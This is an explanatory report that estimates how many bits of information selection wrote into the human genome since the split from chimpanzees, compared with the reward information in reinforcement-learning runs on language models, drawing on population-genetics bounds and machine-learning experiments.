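# How much information human evolution wrote into the genome, compared with a large reinforcement-learning run

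## What is being compared and how information is counted

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both improve a system by trying variants and keeping those that do well. In natural selection, genetic variants become more common when the organisms carrying them leave more offspring than others. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm makes the choices behind the better-scoring attempts more likely. Evolution stores its results in a genome, while training stores them in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The information in both can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory.

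This report compares how many bits selection has written into human DNA with how many bits rewards deliver to a large AI model in training. No published work appears to estimate both, so the totals have to come from separate estimates in population genetics and machine learning.

The question comes from a dispute over whether evolution is a good model of AI training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, yet people use condoms, and that AI developers should likewise not expect to get what they train for. The post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. *the evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 post, rejects the comparison with evolution on the grounds that direct evidence about trained models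 now outweighs any analogy, and that evolution shapes a genome while training shapes the finished "brain". One reply defends evolution as one piece of evidence for the broader claim that good scores in training do not reveal how a system achieves them. Counting bits cannot settle the whole dispute, but several of the arguments depend on quantities that nobody involved has calculated.

### Selection on a population

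A genome is a long string of four letters, the nucleotides A, C, G and T. Copying errors (mutations) change some of these letters, so the members of a population carry different variants. Selection acts when a variant affects how many offspring its carriers have. Chance also changes how common a variant is, because even carriers of a helpful variant can die young. Geneticists call these random changes drift, and they are larger in small populations.

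Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulate about the simplest possible case. Forty individuals each carry one of two variants at a single site. Every generation, the program draws parents for the next forty at random but gives carriers of the better variant a 5% advantage in the draw, and each copy has a 0.005 chance of mutating. The two variants end up equally likely without the advantage, but with it the better variant is more likely, though not certain, after 500 generations. A measure of the information selection writes into the genome has to capture this kind of bias.

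### Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its weights determine the probability of each possible next token. During pretraining, it learns to predict text token by token. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it then attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. One complete attempt is an episode, or rollout. When the episode ends, a program checks the answer and returns a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

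The usual method for turning rewards into better weights is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the rule by which a system picks its actions). Suppose the model attempts one problem four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that baseline gives the successful episode an advantage of +0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm then nudges the weights so that the tokens of the successful episode become more probable and those of the failures less so, in proportion to the advantage. The direction of the nudge is the average, over attempts, of

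Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) · A(y)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the attempt y, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. A(y) is the advantage, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the raw reward in place of A(y). Subtracting the group's average reward is a common refinement, which the AI company Thinking Machines used for the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the weights.

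*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as special cases of one update rule, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f pushes toward better performance, the metric M scales that push in each direction, and the bias b and noise ξ account for the rest. In both selection and reinforcement learning, the score applies to a whole life or a whole episode and doesn't identify the mutation or token that earned it. However, two processes that follow the same rule can pass on very different amounts of information.

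### Bits, entropy and divergence

One bit is the information gained when the possibilities are cut in half. Identifying which of four equally likely nucleotides is at a site takes two halvings, so it gives 2 bits.

Possibilities are often not equally likely, and entropy handles the general case. It is the average number of bits it takes to identify an outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome in turn. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since most tosses surprise nobody.

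Mutual information is how much observing one variable tells us about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains after we observe the first. Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss correctly 90% of the time. The entropy of the result is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If a second person, just as unreliable, passes the report on, the final message is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits about the toss.

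The second person could not have raised it above 0.53, however clever they were. This follows from the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. A limit on how much information a channel can carry therefore also applies to anything that depends on the source only through that channel. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses this inequality to analyse learning systems.

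Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

Hledík and colleagues define genetic information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, where P is the distribution of genomes that evolution produces with selection and Q is the distribution it would produce with mutation and drift but no selection. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P concentrates on outcomes that are rare under Q. Take a site where neutral evolution leaves each nucleotide at 25%. If selection raises one nucleotide to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each, the divergence is 0.7 × log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.4, or 0.64 bits. If selection fixes one nucleotide, so that every member of the population carries it, the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

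Fixing n sites to specified nucleotides stores 2n bits. Ten such sites hold 20 bits, and only about one random sequence in a million (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576) would match all ten. Information in this sense reflects how repeatable evolution is, so sites not under selection add nothing. A second population evolving under identical conditions would probably end up with different nucleotides there.

Counting fixed sites can still miss a lot of information. Hledík and colleagues also simulate a trait that depends on 1,000 sites with two variants each. Selection on each site is so weak that the site contributes only 0.088 bits, equivalent to raising the probability of the better variant from 50% to about 67%. Together the thousand sites hold 88 bits.

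For a model, the natural reference point is its own behaviour before reinforcement learning. Suppose it solves a problem in one attempt out of four, and training then makes it produce only successful attempts, in the same relative proportions as before. Its behaviour on that problem has changed by log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The sum of such figures over thousands of problems does not measure stored information, because one small change to the weights can raise the success rate on all of them at once.

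### Capacity, ceiling and retained information

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Storage capacity is how much information the genome or model can hold, which depends on the genome's length or the number of parameters (weights). A ceiling is the most information that evolution or training could have passed on, regardless of how much was kept. Retained information is what the genome or model still holds at the end.

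Each of these quantities can be calculated for a small training run by Morris and colleagues. Their model had 7.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, giving it a capacity of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits. They trained it on 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits. (The text of the model's attempts contains far more information, but Morris and colleagues argue that without the rewards it holds no signal the model could use to improve.) Training changed only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in all, so it stored at most 208 bits in the model. Accuracy still rose from 76% to 91%.

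The capacity in this run is more than a million times the ceiling, and the ceiling is more than 400 times the 208 bits the model kept. Those bits encode 13 numbers, which act through fixed random matrices on a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge, and they would be meaningless without that model. The experiment shows that most of the improvement fits into a very small update, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary run retains when every parameter is free to change. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the same technique down to a single trainable number to prove guarantees about how well a trained model will do on new problems.

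Capacity is the easiest of the three to look up, which may be why it is cited so often. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, and at 2 bits each it could hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses the genome's size to argue against the idea that evolution was humanity's pretraining. It puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, too small to hold the parameters of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. At 2 bits per base pair the genome is only 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens the argument. The argument is fair about what the genome cannot contain, but it doesn't show how much of the available space selection has filled. Hledík and colleagues expect the genome to hold far less than its maximum, since much of the sequence is to some degree random.

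Comparing the most information that training could provide with the amount a model can store makes sense within one system, where it tests whether the storage is large enough. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which could provide at most 320,000 bits, and compared that with the 3 million parameters of an adapter, a small add-on to the model. The adapter had more than enough capacity, and in their experiments training it alone worked as well as training the whole model.

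Comparing the storage capacity of one system with the information supplied to the other is badly misleading. The genome's capacity of 6 × 10⁹ bits is about 67,000 times the 90,000 bits of reward in the 13-parameter run. This ratio doesn't show that evolution wrote more information, because the capacity of the model's own weights exceeds its reward information by a much larger factor. It shows only that storage capacity tends to be larger than the amount of information supplied.

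A subtler version of this mistake is to compare a ceiling on one side with retained information on the other. A ceiling on evolution, which depends on the size of the population and how much its members differ in fitness, includes everything selection might have written and later lost. For example, a variant can spread while the climate is cold and retreat when it warms. Both changes use capacity that the ceiling counts, but they leave nothing in the genome. Hledík and colleagues point out that much of the effect of strong selection is on how a variant spreads, which makes no difference to the final genome. Rewards can also add nothing new, as when a success repeats a lesson that an earlier one had already taught. The gap between the ceiling and retained information is therefore large on both sides, and there is no reason to think it is equally large. Comparing evolution's ceiling with the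 bits a model retained includes information that evolution lost or never stored, but excludes the same kind of loss in the model. So a ceiling should be compared only with another ceiling, and even then the ratio compares how much each process could have written, and both may have used little of that capacity.

### Where the counting starts and stops

The evolutionary side of the comparison covers the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage several million years ago. Its total includes only the information that selection could have added, or did add, after the split. The first members of the lineage inherited a genome that already held the results of billions of years of selection, which we count separately. The split is a convenient starting point because chimpanzees are still alive, so we can compare their DNA with ours to see what has changed.

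For the AI model, the comparison counts only the reinforcement-learning stage, because pretraining supplies far more information and would obscure that stage's contribution. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of roughly 3 bits of information per token of pretraining text. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which comes to more than 3 × 10¹³ bits.

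The count excludes pretraining, but the result still depends on it. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning succeeds on language models because a strong pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour, so relatively few bits are enough to get it there. The same method could not teach a model language from scratch. The pretrained weights are thus the starting material for reinforcement learning, roughly as the inherited genome was for human evolution. The match is imperfect because selection also built the inherited genome, whereas the pretrained weights come from predicting text, not from rewards.

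The evolutionary window also excludes culture. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope contrasts humans with other species, which pass information to the next generation only through changes to the genome, because whatever an animal learned dies with it. Humans also pass on languages, tools and techniques by teaching, and a count of DNA includes none of this.

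## How much information selection can add per generation

Selection only works if some individuals leave fewer offspring than others, and a species that raises few young will shrink if too many of them fail to reproduce. Geneticists have used this to calculate upper limits on how fast selection can add information to a genome. Their limits range from a fraction of a bit per generation to thousands of bits, so much of the comparison with AI training depends on which is right.

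### Kimura's cost of replacing a gene

When a better variant of a gene replaces an older one, carriers of the older variant leave fewer descendants, and the population must make up the loss with surplus offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane called this the cost of natural selection. He calculated that in mammals selection can't replace variants much faster than once every 300 generations. His model assumed an infinite population, as Motoo Kimura pointed out in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995), so it left out genetic drift.

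Kimura had converted this cost into bits decades earlier. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, measured it as the substitutional load, Lₑ, which is the reduction in average fitness that ongoing replacements cause. Selection then adds information at the rate

H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation

The formula is easiest to follow for organisms with one copy of each gene. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura defines genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. A variant carried by a fraction p of the population has a probability p of reaching fixation by drift alone, so selection that makes its fixation certain adds −log₂ p bits. While the variant spreads, the natural logarithm of its frequency grows each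 generation by the load, which is the difference between its carriers' fitness and the average fitness. Over the whole replacement, the load adds up to −ln p, and dividing this by ln 2 gives the number of bits added. Fixing a variant that starts in one of 1,024 individuals therefore adds 10 bits and requires a total load of 6.9, however many generations it takes.

To estimate Lₑ, Kimura combined Haldane's rate of one replacement per 300 generations with an estimate of the damage that harmful mutations do. He also assumed that evolution adjusts mutation rates and gene dominance to minimize the total load. This gave an Lₑ of 0.199 and a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated a total gain of about 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared. That total implies generations of a year or two, much shorter than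 human ones.

The assumption about minimum load is the weakest part of the estimate. Kimura checked it only against fruit flies, where the mutation rate and dominance it predicted agreed fairly well with observation. Kimura's rate also makes more sense as a ceiling, since it can't be a measure of what the genome stores. At one replacement every 300 generations, 0.29 bits per generation comes to 87 bits per replacement, but a single changed nucleotide holds at most 2 bits.

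### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 by counting offspring, and he restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If each pair has n offspring on average, and two of them survive to breed, selection can multiply the share of the fittest type by at most n/2 in one generation, which limits the information gained to about log₂(n/2) bits. The limit is 1 bit with four offspring per pair and 3 bits with sixteen. All the traits under selection share this total, so Worden expects any one organ or behaviour to gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

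Yudkowsky brought the same reasoning into the debate about AI. His post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the selection pressure on mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation for the whole population, divided among all the variants under selection.

Worden measures information in the traits of a species rather than in its DNA. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while all the members of another have blue, the second species has one more bit of information about eye colour. Halving the spread of body weights, from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg, also adds one bit. The limit applies only to the long-run average. A species descended from moles might regain working eyes in a few generations if its genome still contained the instructions for building them. Its traits would then gain information much faster than the limit allows.

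One of Worden's examples shows why the usual rate might be far below even 1 bit per generation. A new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would produce all 40 bits at once in about one individual in 10¹², so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits that each raise fitness by 2%. Chance gives one individual in sixteen the right 4 bits for the first step. With a 2% advantage, that type takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten steps take 1,300 generations, which gives 0.03 bits per generation before counting the time needed for useful variants to appear.

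The example gets much of its slowness from taking the steps one after another. If each part of the organ helped without the others, and sexual reproduction brought the parts together, all ten could spread in the same 130 generations, and the rate would be ten times higher. Worden argues that recombination can't speed up the spread of a new type. That is true of a single variant, but it doesn't limit how many variants can spread at once. (Worden concedes that the argument is not rigorous.)

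Worden reasons that animal brains have had about 100 million generations to evolve, so at a tenth of a bit per generation they could have gained at most 10 million bits of design. The human brain has expanded rapidly for only about two million years, less than 1% of that time. Worden concludes that it must share nearly all its design with the brains of other primates, and that language can't have required much new circuitry. The paper equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make a generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, the correct number is 80,000, which raises the limit eightfold. Even so, at 1 bit per generation, selection could have added only 80,000 bits to the entire body in that time, less than the 90,000 bits of reward in the 13-parameter training run.

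### MacKay and the effect of recombination

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which selection can add information thousands of times faster than Worden's limit. Each genome in the model is a string of G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good sites. In each generation the population doubles, and then only the fitter half survives to breed.

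In a population whose genomes have 10,000 sites set at random, individuals have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040. If the survivors could only copy themselves, the best genome would soon take over, and further improvement would depend on new mutations. MacKay found that a population without recombination gains roughly 1 bit per generation. Recombination, which shuffles the genomes of two parents in each child, restores much of the lost variety, so the next generation can improve by a similar amount. For random genomes with G sites, the standard deviation is √G/2, so the gain per generation is of the order of √G. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the size Worden uses for humans, this is about 10,000 bits per generation.

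The first of Worden's two objections is that MacKay never properly defines his information, since nobody can tell the good sites from the bad ones by looking at a genome. Hledík and colleagues' definition largely answers this. By their measure, a genome with the good variant fixed at all G sites holds G bits. MacKay's population reaches that state in on the order of √G generations, so it gains on the order of √G bits per generation on average.

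Worden's second objection is that real fitness doesn't add up site by site. How well a protein works depends on how the whole chain of amino acids folds, so its usefulness is not a sum of separate contributions from each amino acid. Cells extract energy through a cycle of chemical reactions that fails if any one enzyme fails. An eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. Worden argues that fitness in all these cases is at least closer to a product than to a sum, so it falls to zero if any one factor is zero.

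Selection can accumulate information quickly even when the fitness effects of variants multiply. In the thousand-site simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each good variant multiplies fitness by 1.01, and selection shifts all the sites at once. The serious difficulty arises when a variant helps only in combination with particular others, because selection then can't act on it separately. MacKay's model is therefore a poor description of how a new enzyme first evolved, but a better one of changes to existing traits, many of which depend on large numbers of variants with small effects. Worden thinks the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits, which sounds like the kind of change that suits MacKay's model best.

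However, MacKay's rate also depends on removing the less fit half of the population every generation. Probably no human population has faced selection that severe and precise for long, so √G is a poor guide to the actual rate. A usable estimate has to depend on how much individuals differ in fitness.

### A bound that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues prove a limit of this kind that holds however the variants interact. They compare all the histories a population might follow under selection with those it might follow under mutation and drift alone. X₀ is the population's makeup at the start (the share of each genotype, or complete genetic type), X₁ is its makeup one generation later, and so on up to X_T. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases.

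A property of divergence called the chain rule allows two ways of adding up the difference between the histories. One starts from the beginning and adds the new divergence that selection creates in each generation. The other starts from the final population and adds the divergence in the routes that led to it. Both give the same total:

D(X₀) + Σ D(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = D(X_T) + Σ D(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁)

The last sum can't be negative. Leaving it out gives a limit on the information gained between the start and the end:

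D(X_T) − D(X₀) ≤ Σ D(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

The next step is to work out how much divergence selection can create in one generation. In the simplest model, each of the N members of the new generation has k parents, so nature makes kN random draws from the old generation. If genotype g makes up a share x_g of the population, a neutral draw picks it with probability x_g. Selection changes this probability to x_g w_g, where w_g is the genotype's relative fitness, its expected number of offspring divided by the average. The divergence between these two sets of probabilities, for a single draw, is the cost of selection:

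C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

The draws are independent, so their divergences add up to kNC. Mutation and recombination then act on the chosen parents' genes in the same way whether or not there was selection. By the data-processing inequality, which also holds for divergence, they can't increase the difference. The result is

information gained per generation ≤ k · N · C

where C is an average over the states the population might be in. The proof covers several standard models of reproduction and any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination.

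The factor k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 when each individual has two parents and selection influences the choice of both. Hledík (2024) explains in *Genetic information and biological optimization* that k has nothing to do with carrying two copies of each chromosome. Sex does not necessarily double the actual gain when k is 2, because recombination can break up gene combinations that selection has favored.

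The bound applies to the makeup of the population, while the comparison with AI is about the genome. But a genome drawn from the population can't hold more information than the population's makeup does, so the bound covers both. In the simulation of 40 individuals with a single site, selection had added 0.8 bits to the population's makeup and 0.43 bits to the genome after 500 generations.

### Fitness differences and the cost of selection

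The cost C depends only on how much genotypes differ in expected offspring, not on differences due to luck. If half the population has a genotype with a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half has one with 0.9, C is 0.0072 bits. The relative fitness variance V, the average squared distance from 1, is 0.01.

When differences are small, there is a simple link between the two:

C ≈ V / (2 ln 2)

This follows from writing each relative fitness as 1 + d. For small d, (1 + d) log₂(1 + d) is close to (d + d²/2) / ln 2. The average of d is zero by definition and the average of d² is V, so the expression averages about V/(2 ln 2). In the example this gives 0.01/1.386, or 0.0072, as expected. The approximation fails under strong selection, but C never exceeds V/ln 2.

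Population size multiplies the result because drift is weaker in a larger population, which makes the effect of selection easier to distinguish from chance. Take a variant with a 1% advantage, carried by half of a population of 10,000 organisms with one copy of each gene. Selection raises its frequency by an average of 0.25 percentage points per generation, while drift typically moves it by 0.5 points up or down. After one generation, the probability distribution of the variant's frequency diverges from the neutral case by 0.18 bits. In a population of 100, the cost C is the same, but drift typically moves the frequency by about 5 points and the divergence is only 0.0018 bits.

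### Why the older limits were lower

The limits that Kimura and Worden found are limits on C. If the fittest genotype has a relative fitness of w, C can't exceed log₂ w. In Worden's case, the fittest type has n offspring per pair when the average is two, so w is n/2 and the cap is log₂(n/2). When the load L is small, log₂ w is close to L/ln 2, which is Kimura's formula. The older results lack the factor kN.

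They lack it because they treated selection as strong and its outcome as certain. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a helpful variant. To guarantee fixation in a single generation, selection would have to let only that individual breed. The cost C would be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The gain would also be 6.6 bits, since drift alone had a 1% chance of fixing the variant. All hundred draws give the same result, so all but the first are redundant. If selection instead raises the variant's chance of fixation only slightly above 1%, the gain from this variant is very small but can be up to 100 times the cost. Weak selection on a great many variants can add up to a large total gain.

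The new bound is also consistent with MacKay's result. His model gives half the population a relative fitness of 2 and the other half zero, which makes C exactly 1 bit. With 10,000 individuals and two selected parents each, the ceiling is 20,000 bits per generation, about twice his rate of roughly 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸ bits. With only 1,000 individuals, the ceiling would be 2,000 bits, so that rate would be impossible. MacKay's and Worden's answers therefore differ mainly because they apply to different kinds of selection, and Worden's is not a general limit on how fast information can accumulate.

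### The example of 600 bits per generation

Hledík and colleagues apply their bound to numbers chosen to resemble human evolution. They take an effective population size of 10,000, two selected parents per individual and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits:

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

This rate is about 2,000 times Kimura's, though only 0.06 bits per individual. Over a million generations it would add up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's storage capacity. A million human generations would take several times as long as the time since the split from the chimpanzee line, so this total isn't an estimate for that period.

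Hledík and colleagues give the fitness variance in this example as 0.018, which seems to be wrong, because a cost of 0.03 bits requires a variance of 0.03 × 2 ln 2, or about 0.042. They probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which would give 0.018. Their thousand-site simulation, with a variance of 0.0017 and a cost of 0.0012 bits, is consistent with the natural logarithm. If they did intend a variance of 0.018, the cost would be 0.013 bits and the ceiling 260 bits per generation. The ceiling is in the hundreds of bits either way, but the error would matter to anyone calculating the cost from a measured variance.

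A variance of 0.042 means that the standard deviation in expected offspring between genotypes is about 20% of the average. Hledík and colleagues call this amount of selection meagre, but their calculation requires all of it to add new information in every generation. They consider it unlikely that the human genome gained 6 × 10⁸ bits in this way. Some selection was probably strong, which takes more variation in fitness for each bit gained, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier adaptations.

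### When selection adds less than the bound allows

The bound comes from dropping the term for the routes that lead to the final population, so it is close to the true gain only when selection has little effect on the route beyond its effect on the outcome. Strong selection changes the route a great deal. In simulations of a population of 100, Hledík and colleagues gave a new variant an advantage of 1%, 2% or 3%. With the 3% advantage, the variant spread considerably faster than it would have by drift, so for a while the population looked very different from a neutral one. Part of that difference disappeared once the variant was fixed or lost, because only the outcome then counted. Selection on a common variant is especially inefficient, because the variant is already unlikely to be lost. They found that considerably less selection is needed overall if it weakens as the variant becomes more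 frequent.

Maintaining old adaptations also uses up part of the limit. Mutations keep damaging working sites, and selection has to remove the damage to keep the genome as it is. Hledík and colleagues followed one site in a population of 100 with a mutation rate of one in 10,000. The site gained most of its information over roughly 10,000 generations, and then the total levelled off. Selection continued to remove new mutations, so the limit still allowed a gain in every generation, but the actual gain was zero. The human lineage inherited a genome full of working sites. Fitness differences caused by damage to those sites count towards V like any others, but removing the damage adds no new information.

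Another bound avoids this problem by using fitness flux, the rate at which a population is adapting, in place of the cost of selection. Fitness flux falls to zero when adaptation stops, however much selection the population needs to maintain its current state. In the same simulations, this bound was looser than the bound based on C early in adaptation and tighter later. Its proof also assumes that the neutral process has reached equilibrium.

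When the environment changes, selection can erase information it added earlier. In *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments*, Guttenberg (2021) simulated 200 organisms, each with a genome of 50 one-bit sites, in two unrelated environments that each rewarded particular values at about a fifth of the sites. During 200 generations in the first environment, the population's information about it rose quickly and then levelled off. After the switch to the second environment, that information decayed roughly exponentially. It decayed faster when the environments rewarded values at a larger share of the sites, because new adaptations then overwrote old ones. Larger populations gained information faster and lost it more slowly.

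Environmental fluctuation doesn't always reduce the information a population holds. With some settings, Guttenberg's organisms briefly held more information about the two environments together than they could have held about one, because they adapted to the second before losing their information about the first.

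## Generations, population size and fitness differences in the human lineage

Multiplying the bound per generation by the number of generations since the split from chimpanzees gives a ceiling for the whole human lineage. With two selected parents and weak selection, the calculation fits on one line:

ceiling ≈ Ne · V · G / ln 2

G is the number of generations and V is the variance in relative fitness between genotypes. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance changes gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. Doubling any of the three doubles the ceiling. Geneticists know G to within about a factor of two, but Ne and V are much harder to estimate for ancestors who lived millions of years ago.

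### The number of generations

Geneticists date the split between humans and chimpanzees by counting the DNA differences between the two species and dividing by the mutation rate. Some of these differences are older than the split, because members of the ancestral population already carried different variants. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* estimates 0.00625 changes per site on each lineage since the DNA of the two species last shared an ancestor, but only 0.00473 since the species separated, so about a quarter of the differences predate the split.

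Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, allowed for this by using stretches of DNA whose family tree differs from the species' tree. In some places, for example, human DNA is closer to the gorilla's than to the chimpanzee's. The more such mismatches, the more variation the ancestral population must have held. They dated the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago.

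The split between humans and chimpanzees may have been earlier. *Generation Length*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate of 7 to 8 million years ago and argues that it fits the fossils better. But the fossils don't settle the date. *Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla* describes a debate over whether the two oldest candidate fossils, which are 6 to 7 million years old, are from before or after the split. Counting new mutations in living families gives much older dates. According to *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock*, the yearly rate found this way would put the common ancestor of human and chimpanzee DNA at 12 million years ago and that of human and orangutan DNA at 31 million. The second date is implausibly old, so the yearly rate has probably not been constant.

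The length of a generation is the average age of parents when they conceive their children. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) estimated it from the kinds of mutations parents pass on, which change as parents age. They measured this effect in 1,247 Icelandic families where the parents' ages were known, then applied it to 25.3 million variants that other researchers had dated. The estimated average generation length was 26.9 ± 3.4 years, with fathers averaging 30.7 and mothers 23.2. Generation length peaked at about 30 years some 38,000 years ago and fell to about 25 years by 6,400 years ago.

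This method assumes that parental age explains most of the change in the mix of mutations. *Limited role of generation time changes* disputes that, so the estimated rises and falls in generation time are less certain than the average. The estimates also cover only 250,000 years, about 4% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Living apes are the best guide to the rest. The review gives generation lengths of 24.6 years for chimpanzees and 19.3 for mountain gorillas, and one reconstruction from living species gives 26.3 years for the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. A round figure of 25 years is reasonable.

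Six million years at 25 years per generation makes 240,000 generations. The count ranges from about 190,000 (5.5 million years at 29 years per generation) to 400,000 (8 million years at 20 years per generation).

DNA changes and mutation rates also give an estimate of the number of generations. *Calibrating the Human Mutation Rate via Ancestral Recombination Density in Diploid Genomes* cites published rates from about 1 × 10⁻⁸ per site per generation in family studies to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in comparisons between species. Dividing 0.00473 changes per site by these rates gives between 190,000 and 470,000 generations. This estimate isn't fully independent of dates, because the faster rates depend partly on assumed split dates, but it supports a working figure of 250,000.

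### Why the effective population size is so small

Ne comes from how much people's DNA differs. In a population of constant size, two copies of the same stretch of DNA trace back to a shared ancestor who lived, on average, 2Ne generations ago. Mutations have built up on both lines since then, so the expected number of differences per site is

2 × 2Ne × μ = 4Neμ

where μ is the mutation rate per generation. Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one site in a thousand. With a mutation rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, this gives an Ne of 10,000, the traditional figure. With a family-based rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, it gives about 21,000.

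More than 8 billion people are alive today, and even in prehistory the head count must usually have been well above Ne. Children and old people add to the head count but don't breed. Some adults raise many children and others none, which strengthens drift. The largest effect comes from changes in population size over time, because drift is strongest when a population is small. If a population spends nine generations at 100,000 and one at 1,000, its long-term Ne is the harmonic mean of these sizes, only about 9,200. Today's 8 billion people have hardly affected the long-term Ne of humans, since rapid growth began only a few hundred generations ago.

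The ceiling adds up what selection could do in each generation, so it depends on the arithmetic mean of the population size, which is 90,100 in this example. An Ne inferred from diversity can therefore be far too low for calculating the ceiling. But using recent head counts would make it absurdly high. At a selection cost of 0.03 bits, a population of 8 billion would have a ceiling of 4.8 × 10⁸ bits in a single generation. The ceiling applies to information in the makeup of the whole population, including the frequencies of many rare variants, and one generation of selection can't put anything like that much into a typical genome. The estimates below therefore exclude the recent population explosion.

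### How population size changed

With an Ne of 10,000, the shared ancestor of two DNA copies lived an average of 20,000 generations (500,000 years) ago. Present-day diversity therefore provides little information about the first several million years of the lineage. Yoo and colleagues used mismatched family trees to look further back, and estimated an average Ne of 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees.

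*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* uses the age of the shared ancestor of 60 copies of a gene to estimate when the population shrank. With a constant effective population size (Ne) of 10,000, 2% of genes should have a shared ancestor more than 2 million years old, but with an Ne of 100,000, almost all should. The observed share was 19%. The best fit was an Ne of 100,000 until about 980,000 years ago and 10,000 afterwards.

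If that is right, the lineage spent about five of its six million years at a size of 100,000, and the ordinary average is about 85,000. That average would make the ceiling 8.5 times as high as the traditional Ne does. A single sudden drop is a simplification, though. Using a method that infers population history from individual genomes, *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reports a decline between 2 million and 500,000 years ago and a recovery by 200,000 years ago. The ancestors of today's Europeans and Asians then shrank to less than a tenth of their earlier peak, while those of the Khoisan, in southern Africa, fell only to about three quarters of theirs.

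Such curves can mislead, because a population that splits and later merges leaves traces in DNA that look like changes in size. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* finds that two ancestral populations that separated and later mixed fit human DNA better than a single mixing population does. The methods also become unreliable further back in time. In *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data*, every individual's curve shows a steep change in population size 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, or only 1.5 to 2 million years ago at 25 years per generation. The researchers consider this change a likely artifact. The figure of 85,000 is therefore a rough guess, but a constant 10,000 is probably too low.

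### The disputed bottleneck

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and claimed that our ancestors had dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals. The population supposedly stayed that small for 117,000 years, from about 930,000 to 813,000 years ago.

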